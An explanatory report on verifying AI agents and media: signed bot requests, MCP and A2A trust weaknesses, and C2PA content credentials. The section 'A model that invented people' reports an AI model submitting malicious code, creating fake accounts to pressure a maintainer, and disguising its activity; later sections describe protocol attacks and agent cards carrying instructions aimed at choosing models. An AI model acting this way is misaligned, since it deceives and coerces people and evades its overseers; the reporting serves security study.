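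In a reverse lookup, the site uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the name for the request's IP address, then checks that the name leads back to the same address. If the name ends in Google's domain, the request came from Google's network. This works well for a company with its own network, but for an agent on rented servers the lookup usually returns the cloud company's name, which the agent shares with thousands of unrelated customers.

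Kim and colleagues estimated how often impostors used the names of well-known bots in web requests to Duke University. They noticed that most bots send nearly all their traffic from one network. When 90% of the requests under a name came from one network, they treated those from any other network as probably false. By that measure, impostors made 26 of the 831 requests under the name of Skype's link-preview bot (3.1%) and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of Baidu's search crawler (2.5%), both well above Googlebot's share.

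These figures are rough. Duke's own filters may have turned away many impostors before the researchers could count them, so a site without filters might see more. The method misses impostors that use the same network as the real bot. This is a particular problem for GPTBot, whose usual network belongs to Microsoft, which rents servers to the public. The method would also count a company's real bots as impostors if they ran on another network. Firms that sell bot blocking see far more traffic than one university, but they profit when impersonation looks common.

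### How a site checks a signature

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. Suppose an invented company, Larder, runs an agent that books restaurant tables. Under Meunier and Major's draft, a visit to a restaurant's site goes like this:

1. Larder makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request for the booking page. Its software signs at least the restaurant's domain name and Larder's web address, along with the time of signing and an expiry time.
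3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and Larder's address.
4. The restaurant's site, or the proxy service in front of it, fetches Larder's file over an encrypted connection and finds the right key. It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The site checks the signature with that key. If the signature fits and has not expired, the site applies whatever rule it has for Larder.

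An impostor without the secret key fails at the last step. Larder can move its agent to another cloud company without telling anyone, because the check doesn't depend on where the request came from. Larder can also replace its key by listing the old and new keys together for a while, because the site recognises Larder by its web address, which stays the same.

A signature protects only the parts of a request it covers, and the required minimum includes the restaurant's domain but not the page. Anyone who obtained a copy of a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on any page of that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and an agent can choose to sign the page address too.

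The minimum signature also does not cover data the agent submits, such as the number of guests. A faulty proxy between the agent and the restaurant could change a booking from four guests to forty, and the signature would still pass. Agents can protect submitted data too, but the draft does not require it because most bots only read pages.

The signature need not cover even the user-agent string. A request with Larder's valid signature could still have "Googlebot" in that string, so a site has to identify the caller by the signature and ignore the name.

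Stolen keys are a bigger gap because Web Bot Auth, unlike the vehicle system, has no revocation list. If a thief copies Larder's key, Larder can remove it from the file, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's saved copy expires. The sample file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a site that fetched the file just before Larder removed the key would accept the thief's requests for almost a day afterward.

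### What the restaurant learns

A valid signature ties the call to Larder's web address, so the restaurant can limit the number of requests from each operator or sort a log by operator. It does not show that Larder is honest, even if the agent also signs a statement of its purpose.

The restaurant also does not know whether the guest agreed. A request may carry two signatures, perhaps one from Larder and one from a company whose platform Larder uses, but Meunier and Major specify that the second does not express consent or delegation. If the agent books the wrong evening, the restaurant can show whose agent called but not what the guest asked for.

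A valid signature also does not show that an AI model was involved in the request, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). This matters to services that are built for agents and try to limit abuse by scripts, much as sites for people use CAPTCHAs to keep programs out.

### Who signs and who checks in 2026

The IETF's working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its first official draft on 1 September 2026. The group's charter had called for finished specifications to go to the IETF's steering group in April and a guide to running the system in August, and both dates had already passed. The details of the draft may still change.

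Google is testing the protocol on some of its AI agents, but those agents do not sign every request, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS lookups and user-agent strings. For sites that cannot wait for the signature check, it suggests sending the page at once, checking the signature afterwards, and applying any penalty to the caller's later requests. That may be acceptable for an article, but a restaurant using this method would confirm a booking before checking the signature.

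OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish keys, according to *Web Bot Auth — verifiable bot identity*, a guide for site owners. Publishing a key does not show how many requests a company signs. Cloudflare checks signatures in its network and has added a "Signed agents" programme to its older list of verified bots. Google says that the major bot-detection services, delivery networks and firewalls support the protocol, while according to the guide the number of verifiers is small. Both can be right, because a few companies handle traffic for a very large number of sites.

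A valid signature lets a site admit a known agent with some confidence, but most web requests still carry none, and a site can infer little from a missing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 requests under the name Google-Agent carried a valid signature. A site could admit those 40 straight away, but it would have to run the old checks on the other 60, which would include any impostors.

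Each operator can protect its own agents from impersonation without waiting for every bot to sign. If Google signed every request from one agent and announced that it did, any site that checks signatures could refuse unsigned requests under that agent's name. Intersection warnings between cars don't allow this, because each warning depends on the other vehicle sending messages, and a driver cannot choose which vehicle comes round the corner.

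### Power for the companies in the middle

The IETF charter commits the working group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and to examining how the new methods affect the web's openness. The concern is that a few large proxy services will decide which agents can use the web.

The protocol doesn't track agents' reputations or give sites a way to tell one another how an agent behaved, and a single site rarely receives enough requests to judge. If an agent spreads 10,000 requests a day evenly over 5,000 sites, each site receives two. A proxy service that handles a fifth of those sites receives 2,000, which is enough to notice a pattern. Site owners will rely on the proxy's judgment, and many will never change its default settings. If Cloudflare alone refused an agent, the agent could lose access to a fifth of web domains at once. The protocol's draft has two authors, one from Cloudflare and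 one from Google.

*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a log study of one site behind Cloudflare, shows how much a site owner can depend on an intermediary to identify agents. The study counted page fetches by AI assistants only if Cloudflare had marked them as verified. Nearly all the counted fetches came from ChatGPT-User. Claude-User made up less than 0.2%, and no request from Perplexity-User was verified. Perplexity's fetcher may not have visited, or it may have visited without being verified, because Cloudflare had removed Perplexity from its verified list in 2025. An owner who looks only at verified traffic cannot tell which happened.

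Nobody needs a proxy company's permission to use the protocol. Any operator can publish a key, and any site can use it to check signatures without prior arrangement. The old system also favoured large intermediaries, because keeping address lists up to date for hundreds of bots is tedious and most site owners leave it to a service. A small site that checks signatures itself would depend less on such services.

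This defence works for identity but much less well for reputation. According to the guide for site owners, a typical site is likely to get the checks through its delivery network before changing any code, so the same few companies will probably both verify agents' identities and judge their reputations.

### Small crawlers and web archives

The charter covers web archivers and link checkers as well as AI companies, and it acknowledges that the new methods can add to the burden on bots and sites. To sign requests, a small operator needs only a key pair, a file on a website and some extra code, whereas a dedicated block of IP addresses takes money and specialist knowledge. A university archive that rents cloud machines could gain a stable identity for the first time by signing its requests.

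The archive has to keep its key file online, because while the file is unreachable, sites without a saved copy cannot link the archive's requests to its address. Meunier and Major require sites that have a copy to keep it, because otherwise an outage at one operator would cancel that operator's keys everywhere.

An unfamiliar archive can get a signing key more easily than it can get recognition, because a site owner learns very little from its signature. Large operators do not have this problem, because site owners already know their names and often want their traffic.

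The danger to small operators would grow if sites refused all unsigned requests. Unmaintained link checkers would stop working, and so would archives with no programmer available to add signatures. The guide lists blocking unsigned traffic by default as a common mistake because it would also shut out most browsers.

### Identity without anonymity

Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and say it is the wrong choice for an agent that does not want to identify itself. To protect the people behind agents, they advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a product, not an individual. All of Larder's customers would then look alike to the restaurant, so it could not use the signature to limit one customer who keeps booking tables and not turning up. It would have to limit Larder as a whole.

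*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the rate of requests without tying a request to a particular sender. *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) lists related ideas, such as a credential that shows only that its holder is a longstanding user, or one that allows a fixed number of searches.

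Such credentials give up some of the continuity that Web Bot Auth provides, because a site that cannot link two visits cannot use good behavior on the first as a reason to trust the second. They also have to be issued by someone. Meunier lists the AI company, the proxy service, the site itself and a third party as candidates, so proxy services could take on this role as well.

### Agents inside a person's own browser

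Some agents work in the user's own browser, clicking and typing as the user would. The site sees the user's home IP address, the browser's usual user-agent string and, if the user has logged in, the user's account. The old checks pass because everything they examine belongs to the user. Meunier notes that such tools make it increasingly unclear whether a request comes from a person or a program.

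The company behind the agent has a reason not to sign its requests, since a site may turn away a signed agent when it would have admitted the same request as an ordinary visit. The user then loses a booking because the agent identified itself, and there is no penalty for leaving the request unsigned.

Users can argue that the agent is a tool, like a password manager that fills in forms, and that a site has no right to ask how a customer operates it. That seems reasonable when the user is watching and approves the final step. It is less convincing when the agent runs unattended for hours, or when a site limits tickets per person and needs to know that a person is buying. The account shows who is paying, but not whether that person agreed to the purchase.

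The working group will not settle the argument, because its charter excludes both authenticating the person behind an agent and telling unsigned bots apart from people. A site can instead let users grant an agent its own limited access to their accounts. Its records would then distinguish the agent's activity from the user's, but only if the agent uses that access.

Other researchers try to recognize the software by its traits. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent AI tools to test sites and collected their fingerprints, the technical details that a browser and its connection reveal. A fingerprint can suggest that a program is at work, but it cannot show whether the user sent it.

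### A model that invented people

An operator can be honest while its agent lies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, learned this during a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In October, AISI (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

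AISI's *Incident Report*, its first account of the case, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. GitHub, which hosted the project, helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI cautioned that a few events under these conditions do not show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

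A site that vetted operators would have had no reason to refuse AISI. If AISI's network had signed everything the agent sent, GitHub might have noticed that requests from several supposed people all came from one operator. But under the draft the client decides whether to sign, so the signing would have to happen somewhere the agent could not avoid, such as a gateway that carries all its traffic. AISI's security team actually discovered the activity when it noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, and a person who read the code protected the project.

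Asking the agent what it is doing would have been a poor safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. A website that admits an agent because of its signed statement of purpose would be relying on the same kind of answer.

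## Agent protocols that rely on self-description

A site can identify the operator of an agent from a signed web request. Agents also hand work to outside tools and other agents, and must decide which ones to trust with it. Under the two main protocols for this, MCP and A2A, agents base that decision largely on what each provider writes about itself.

### What MCP and A2A do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. A company that wants AI applications to use its calendar or customer database runs an MCP server, a program that lists its tools with a name and a plain-language description of each. The application's language model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and sends it the inputs. With a shared protocol, ten applications and twenty services need 30 implementations, one each, instead of 200 separate connectors.

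According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, MCP's designers had in mind a single application talking to a program on the same computer. The user had chosen to install that program. Many MCP servers now run on the internet, and an application may connect to one whose owner the user has never heard of.

In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that more than 150 organisations support it. The agent that hands over the work, called the client, sees the other agent's card, a task number and a series of status reports, but not its tools, model or reasoning. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their products work. A2A is often used with MCP, since an agent that accepts a job over A2A may call several MCP servers to do it.

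### A contract sent for translation

Suppose an importer asks its agent to have a confidential contract translated from Portuguese. The agent fetches a translation company's agent card from a fixed address on the company's website. The card lists the company's name, description and skills, the address for sending work and the kind of credentials to present. The encrypted connection shows which domain the card came from, but the card contains only what the company says about itself.

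The importer's agent may compare several cards before it chooses. It uses a language model that relies mostly on the free-text description, tags and sample requests for each skill. Ghumare says the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation. The protocol includes no test of whether the company can translate Portuguese.

Next, the agent authenticates itself with a key or an access token, as the card specifies. The translation company can then identify the client, but the client learns nothing new about the company.

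The importer's agent then sends the contract. The translation agent either replies at once or opens a task and reports on its progress. A status of "working" means only that the translation agent has chosen that status. The translation agent can also pause the task to ask for more information or another credential, and the importer's agent has to accept that the job needs it.

Finally, the translation agent marks the task completed and returns a file. The importer can now check the translation independently, perhaps by paying a second translator to read a few pages. It still cannot find out whether the company kept a copy of the contract, or whether another firm did the work.

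### Eleven weaknesses with every rule obeyed

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the A2A version 1.0 specification, not in any company's software. They used AI models to break the specification into 929 statements, and from these built a map of every state an interaction can be in and every permitted move between states. They searched the map for ways a participant could obey every rule and still defeat one of the protocol's security goals.

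Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and judged four to be mistakes. The table groups the 11 by stage, beside the claims the client has to accept at each stage.

| Stage | What the client takes on trust | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The skills, identity and address on the card | 2 |
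| Authentication | Which credentials the card asks for | 0 |
| Start of the task | That the agent keeps its clients' conversations apart | 1 |
| Work in progress | Status reports and partial results | 4 |
| Interruption | That the job needs the extra information or credentials | 4 |
| End of the task | That "completed" means completed | 0 |

The counts do not measure severity. For example, two of the four weaknesses at the interruption stage can do no more than leave a task stuck, because A2A sets no time limit on paused tasks and does not stop agents from waiting on one another in a circle.

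Lotfi and colleagues considered two others the most serious. One is that the rules do not specify who owns a conversation. An agent can remember earlier exchanges with a client under a conversation number, so even an agent that follows the rules exactly may use one client's history to answer another client's request. The importer's negotiating position could leak to a competitor that uses the same translator.

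The second concerns chains of agents, where each agent knows only the one that called it. Suppose the translation agent passes the contract to a terminology agent at another firm, which needs a login for a paid dictionary. The request goes back up the chain and reaches the importer as if the translation agent had made it. The importer cannot tell who wants the login, and the dictionary's owner cannot tell who the firm is acting for. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, so that agents in between cannot read them, but that is hard to do when the protocol does not identify that agent.

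The researchers assumed that every party also used every optional protection, including signed cards, so universal signing would remove none of the eleven weaknesses. A company can fix some of them in its own software, for example by checking who started a conversation. The study did not examine deployed agents, so it does not show how many have these fixes. The committee that maintains A2A has responded to the two reports and is working on them with the researchers.

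*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two smaller protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). It identifies twelve risks, four each for setting up an agent, running it and updating it, and rates each by likelihood and impact. Some risks arise only with time. For example, an agent can behave well until others depend on it and then change, which a check at discovery cannot detect. The ratings are expert judgments based on the protocols' documents, because few public deployments existed to supply incident data.

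### What a signature adds to a card

The first version of A2A had no signatures on cards. The protocol now specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, but signing was still optional as of 2 November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis.

The value of a signature depends on where the client gets the public key. A2A allows the card to point to the key's location, so someone who substitutes a whole card can also substitute the pointer. Lotfi and colleagues list this as the other weakness at the discovery stage and recommend that clients take keys only from sources they already trust.

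Even with the right key, the signature verifies only who wrote the card's claims. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sorted the ways a card can mislead into ten classes. Three influence the choice of agent, for example through invented performance figures or instructions addressed to the model that reads the card. Three misdescribe what the agent does. The other four help a card get past automated checks, for example by hiding a suspicious line in a long, otherwise harmless description.

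The researchers then requested a card from each of 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people read them all and, after discussion, classed 282 as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included the claim that, for questions of that kind, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". A person would dismiss that as advertising, but a model choosing an agent may treat it as an instruction. The two readers disagreed about ten cards, always over whether a card was harmless or suspicious. Because marketing and manipulation overlap, no filter can separate them cleanly.

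The team also tested nine language models as filters. On the 310 real cards, the most accurate model flagged 25 of the 28 bad ones and 14 of the 282 harmless ones, so more than a third of the cards it flagged were harmless. Another model caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards. A company using it would turn away almost half of the honest agents. On 260 invented deceptive cards, individual models caught between 26% and 92%. Two clients with different filters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same card. None of these tests covers an agent that describes itself modestly and then misuses the contract.

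### What researchers found on the public internet

The best figures on authentication come from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found 7,973 live servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.6% let anyone use their tools without credentials, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account.

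The 40.6% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers in a random sample the team examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

Servers that do ask for credentials often handle them badly. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. On 115 of them, at least one flaw involved open registration, which lets any application sign itself up as a client. Open registration is common because server owners cannot know in advance which of the many desktop programs and coding tools people will connect with, and approving each one by hand would be impractical.

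Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a higher figure from July, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth. That share includes any servers protected only by a fixed key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.6%, but the two studies found their servers in different ways, so the gap is weak evidence of a trend. Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's own machine without access controls.

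Names are another weak point, because anyone can publish an MCP server to the registries from which developers install packages. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined packages in npm, a very large registry, and found 408 groups whose names differed only by an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about 330 of those groups (80.6%), the packages came from different developers. These packages are not necessarily impostors, since several people can legitimately write connectors for the same service, but a user who half remembers a name could install the wrong one.

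There is little data on A2A. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, tried 20,185 working web addresses of companies that offer APIs, and only 65 providers served an agent card. That is about one for every 310 addresses, far more than the one domain in 116,000 that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found, but Lane searched the part of the web where cards were most likely.

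Lane judged that only ten of the 65 cards fully met the specification and that 41 had serious structural faults. This grading looks too harsh, because some of the cards that failed may have been following version 1.0. Lane faulted cards for including a field called "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires, and for lacking one called "url", which version 1.0 dropped, according to Ghumare.

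There seem to be no published figures on how many cards carry a signature, how many clients check signatures, or how often A2A agents require authentication.

### Why optional protection stays weak

A signature on a card helps only if the client checks it. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and checking as separate features that developers must switch on. As with signed web requests, the protection therefore works only when both sides take part.

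A provider gains little by being the first to sign its cards, because clients that never check signatures give it no extra business. A client that refuses unsigned cards loses most of its suppliers, and signatures don't show which of the remaining ones can translate. Clients therefore do better to accept unsigned cards, so an impostor doesn't need a signature either. A provider can avoid this problem only by announcing that it signs everything, as an operator of web agents can.

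A contract passed along a chain of agents is no safer than it is with the least careful one. If four agents handle it and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so properly, the chance that all four do is 66%. An importer may choose its translator with great care and still bear the loss when a subcontractor saves itself some work by storing the contract on an open server.

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) assessed A2A from published work but tested two other systems. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) let developers leave out message signatures, and configurations without them allowed messages to be altered and data to leak. CORAL, a protocol that uses a blockchain for identity and payments, was designed to check messages, but its public software failed to check properly who was connecting and what they were allowed to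 do. Compulsory rules would therefore help only as far as the software applies them.

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 tightens the rules on authorisation, bringing them closer to common OAuth practice, and moves away from the open registration that caused so many flaws. Authorisation is still optional, although servers reached over the web "should" implement it, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software.

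### Rival protocols, old versions and missing rules

Some participants are absent because they use a different system. An agent that understands only ANP or CORAL cannot answer an A2A request unless somebody builds a bridge, so each rival divides the market much as the two radio standards divided equipped cars. The number of rivals fell slightly when ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, so Louck and colleagues tested a protocol that was already being phased out.

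Agents that use different versions of the same protocol may also be unable to communicate. A2A 1.0 changed the message format, so a client that supports only version 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. Agents can support both, and the official toolkits help with that, but the JavaScript toolkit did not fully support 1.0 until four months after the specification was final. Earlier, version 0.3 had moved the card to a new address. Fifteen of the 65 providers in Lane's survey still used the old address, which up-to-date clients do not check. These companies had not decided to opt out, and probably did not know that those clients could not find them.

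Other gaps affect everyone who uses the protocols as written. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether five protocols could support agents that must decide something together, such as whether a new computer system meets a bank's legal duties. They looked for six features: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human and an audit trail. No protocol had voting, a record of dissent or referral to a human. They gave each protocol up to two points per feature, and the highest score was two out of twelve. MCP and A2A scored one each.

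The low scores partly reflect the choice of test. Most uses of A2A resemble hiring a contractor, such as a translator, and don't require a vote. Referral to a human matters more. Kang and Diponegoro mark it as absent from A2A because the protocol sets no conditions for involving a person. An A2A task can pause for a human's approval, as Ghumare describes, but the agent doing the work decides when to pause, and a reckless agent is the least likely to do so.

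The importer might also want to impose its own terms, for example that no other firm may see the contract. Its agent can write this in the message, but A2A keeps no verifiable record of the agents a task passes through, so the importer could not tell whether the translator had complied. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the protocol leaves the legal relationship between the two organisations outside its scope. The importer would need an ordinary legal agreement with the translation company, which defeats some of the purpose of finding a translator automatically.

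### Proposed repairs

A registry, a searchable catalogue of agents, could refuse confusing names, remove known impostors and tell providers about their mistakes. Lane's catalogue already lists the faults in each card so that the card's owner can correct them. Lane blames many of these faults on the lack of such feedback. A2A lets clients find cards through a registry, but Ghumare notes that no standard registry exists.

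*Cartograph* (2026) proposes that the registry's operator, not the provider, write and sign the descriptions of MCP tools. The operator may use the provider's text as a hint but never copies it verbatim. This would keep most sales talk and hidden instructions away from the model that chooses tools. It would also make the operator's accuracy and impartiality critical, since an operator that sells its own tools could describe them more favorably.

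Lotfi and colleagues suggest third-party certificates to guard against false claims about skills. A translators' association could sign a statement, valid until a set date, that an agent had passed its Portuguese test. The client would keep its own list of associations it trusts. A certificate would show that the agent passed, but not that it will do the job well or keep the contract private.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines several such measures. An agent's identity would record its developer, exact code, operator and the setting in which it runs, each backed by its own signature. An agent could pass on to a subcontractor only permissions it held itself, and it would sign a log of its actions so that it could not later deny them. These measures would deal with much of the confusion in long chains. InterSAGE is so far a design, without performance tests, and it requires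 every agent in a chain to adopt it. The team's previous system recorded identities on a blockchain, and its costs and delays limited where it could be used.

Records of past conduct could help where advance checks cannot. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets clients publish scores for agents and withdraw them later. The blockchain prevents anyone from quietly deleting a bad score, but it doesn't show whether a score is honest or the agent's owner bought it. In the simulations where vehicles rated one another, the system failed badly once colluders supplied enough of the ratings. Records also take time to build up, and Padilla found that 41.6% of the MCP servers online in one survey had disappeared three days later. An operator with a bad record can also start again under a new name.

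### Standards work at the end of 2026

A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, on 17 August 2026, but the two protocols remain separate specifications. A2A's card format is settled for now because version 1.0 has been final since March.

There is less agreement on how to find agents. The IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (July 2026), a working draft, surveys the ways an agent can locate tools and other agents. According to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, a Linux Foundation group is drafting a catalogue file where an organisation would list all its MCP servers and A2A agents, with ways to verify them. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* describes other proposals that start from the domain name system. If several of these are adopted, a small provider will have to publish in all of them or accept that some clients will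 never find it.

### The case for open entry

Strict entry rules would keep out some dishonest agents, but also some useful ones. One of the ten cards that met Lane's standard belongs to Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish, and Lane thought it cleaner than most of the cards from large companies. An archive like that would probably not pay for an audit or an identity check. Lane estimates that publishing a valid card takes twenty minutes. Making that harder now would hurt A2A, because few cards exist and clients have little reason to look for agents until there are more.

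Whoever approves new entrants would also gain power over the market, just as proxy services have gained power over web crawlers. A registry that charged for listing or favoured its owner's agents could do more damage than a few exaggerated agent cards.

The certificates that Lotfi and colleagues propose avoid part of this conflict, because the client would require one only for sensitive tasks. Anyone could still publish a card. The importer's agent could send a restaurant menu to an unknown translator and check the result, but it would require a certificate from an association on its own list before sending the contract.

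## How a Content Credential is made and where it gets lost

A Content Credential usually travels inside the picture it describes, so any program that saves a new copy of the picture can drop the credential. An agent card stays at a web address its owner controls, and a client can always fetch a fresh copy from there.

### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded road with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera records facts about the picture, called assertions, such as the time and that a camera captured it. As Wersényi and Koech (2026) explain, the camera gathers the assertions into a statement called the claim, signs the claim with its secret key, and stores the assertions, claim and signature in the picture file as one package, the manifest.

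One assertion contains the hash, a number calculated from the file's bytes that ties the record to this picture. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash (*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, 2025). An outside service can add a signed timestamp, which proves that the record was signed before the camera's certificate expired.

The certificate belongs to the camera or program, not to the photographer. A newspaper that wants its name in the record adds a second signature, using a certificate that IPTC says costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year. An image generator builds its manifest the same way a camera does, but includes an assertion that AI made the picture.

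An editor then crops the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. A cooperating editing program keeps the camera's manifest as history, adds a new one that lists the crop and contains a new hash, and signs it. After three such edits, the file may hold four manifests.

When somebody opens the picture, the viewing program checks the newest signature, certificate and hash. If all three pass, it can show who signed the picture and what happened to it. However, the hash does not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard lets the check skip certain parts, so a picture can pass even if those parts have changed. The paper argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any part of the file.

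Six parties have to cooperate before a viewer sees the record.

| Party | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Maker (camera or image generator) | Create and sign the record |
| Editor | Keep the old record and add one for the changes |
| Publisher | Keep the record in its picture library and website software |
| Delivery network | Pass the record on, or sign the resized copy |
| Platform | Read the record, keep it and show it |
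| Viewing program | Find the record, check it and display the result |

### Pictures that never had a record

Most of the cameras on IPTC's list of products that sign are high-end models, although Google's Pixel phones also sign. Image generators could sign more easily, since they are software and already have the file. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found that most did not. They saved at least two images from each service and searched the files, the documentation and any available code for a machine-readable mark. Nineteen services (38%) had one, and only five of those used C2PA. The table shows how the 19 were spread.

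| Kind of service | Tested | With any machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that use their own models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini | 10 | 8 |
| Apps and websites that connect to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and demonstrations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and websites that run others' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. The count may also be slightly low, because the researchers could search for an invisible watermark only if its owner had published a detector, and they found only two detectors.

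A company's marking does not automatically carry over to products that others build on its model. OpenAI and Stability AI marked pictures in their own services, but the researchers found that pictures from apps built on such companies' models often had no mark. The app's owner would have had to switch marking on or add it separately, and customers often prefer unmarked pictures.

The gap is probably widest for people who run a model on their own computers. None of the five popular open models that the researchers tried through Hugging Face's own web tool added a mark. Somebody who downloads such a model generates the files themselves, with no company to sign them. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect people to create more and more content offline this way, according to their Microsoft study, *Media Integrity and Authentication*.

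### What happens inside a newsroom

CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, traced its pictures from camera to web page and tested signing at each step. *Building Trust in the AI Era* (Armstrong, 2025), a conference presentation by the specialist in charge, lists what went wrong.

The problems began with the camera's certificate, which other companies' tools did not always recognise. Once CBC had signed a picture again, it no longer worked with the camera maker's own checking service. Pictures from a phone app that signs at capture lost their records when staff downloaded them from CBC's picture library. A commercial add-on for the library left out facts such as the creation date and had trouble keeping earlier records.

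Editing caused subtler errors. In some tests with a camera that signs its pictures, staff edited a picture with Adobe's AI tool Firefly, but the checking tool listed only "Other edits". A viewer would have seen a valid record without learning that AI had changed the picture. Adobe Express, one of the programs in use, did not sign pictures at all.

Then the delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a website's files on servers around the world, often removed whatever was left. These networks routinely shrink images, since a photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide and a phone needs perhaps 800. The network saves the smaller picture as a new file, usually without the captions, credits and other hidden data, so that the page loads faster.

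Site owners can tell most delivery networks to keep this data, according to IPTC. That setting saves captions and credits, but it isn't enough to keep a signed record valid, because the smaller picture has different bytes and no longer matches the old hash. Somebody has to sign every size the site serves.

CBC first responded by signing some pictures by hand and putting a link in the caption to a page where readers can check the signed original. This works without the delivery network's help, but only for readers who click, and a saved copy of the picture doesn't include the link. CBC was replacing its picture library and publishing software, and Armstrong hoped to build automatic signing into the new ones.

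Publishers also remove records on purpose. A camera's record may contain the exact time and place of a photograph, which could expose a source. The standard allows publishers to redact such details, but many tools do not support this yet. IPTC therefore advises news publishers, for now, to remove all earlier records and add a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for. Readers then have to rely on the publisher's account of the photograph because they no longer have the camera's record.

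### Fifteen pictures in 6,845

IPTC runs a crawler that measures how many news pictures still have a record when they reach the public. Once a month, the crawler visits a curated list of major news publishers around the world, takes up to 20 recent articles from each and examines the main picture in each article (IPTC, *About Metawatch*, 2026).

In the run of 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) had a C2PA record, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Thirteen of the records were valid. One picture had changed after signing, which IPTC says is typically caused by a delivery network, and another had an expired certificate.

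Four of the 15 records came from IPTC's own website, where the organisation signs its pictures. Of the other 11, six had OpenAI's certificate, three had Adobe's and two had Canva's. None had the certificate of a camera maker or a newspaper. So more than half of these 11 records were probably on pictures that AI had made or altered, and the news photographs that the standard was partly meant to protect had almost none.

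The share has since grown. In the run of 1 November, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found a record in 0.54% of 7,350 pictures from 477 publishers, or about 40 pictures. The true share for all news pictures is probably lower, because publishers are more likely to keep hidden data in an article's main picture than in the small ones around it. But the crawler does not count video, which France Télévisions signs every day.

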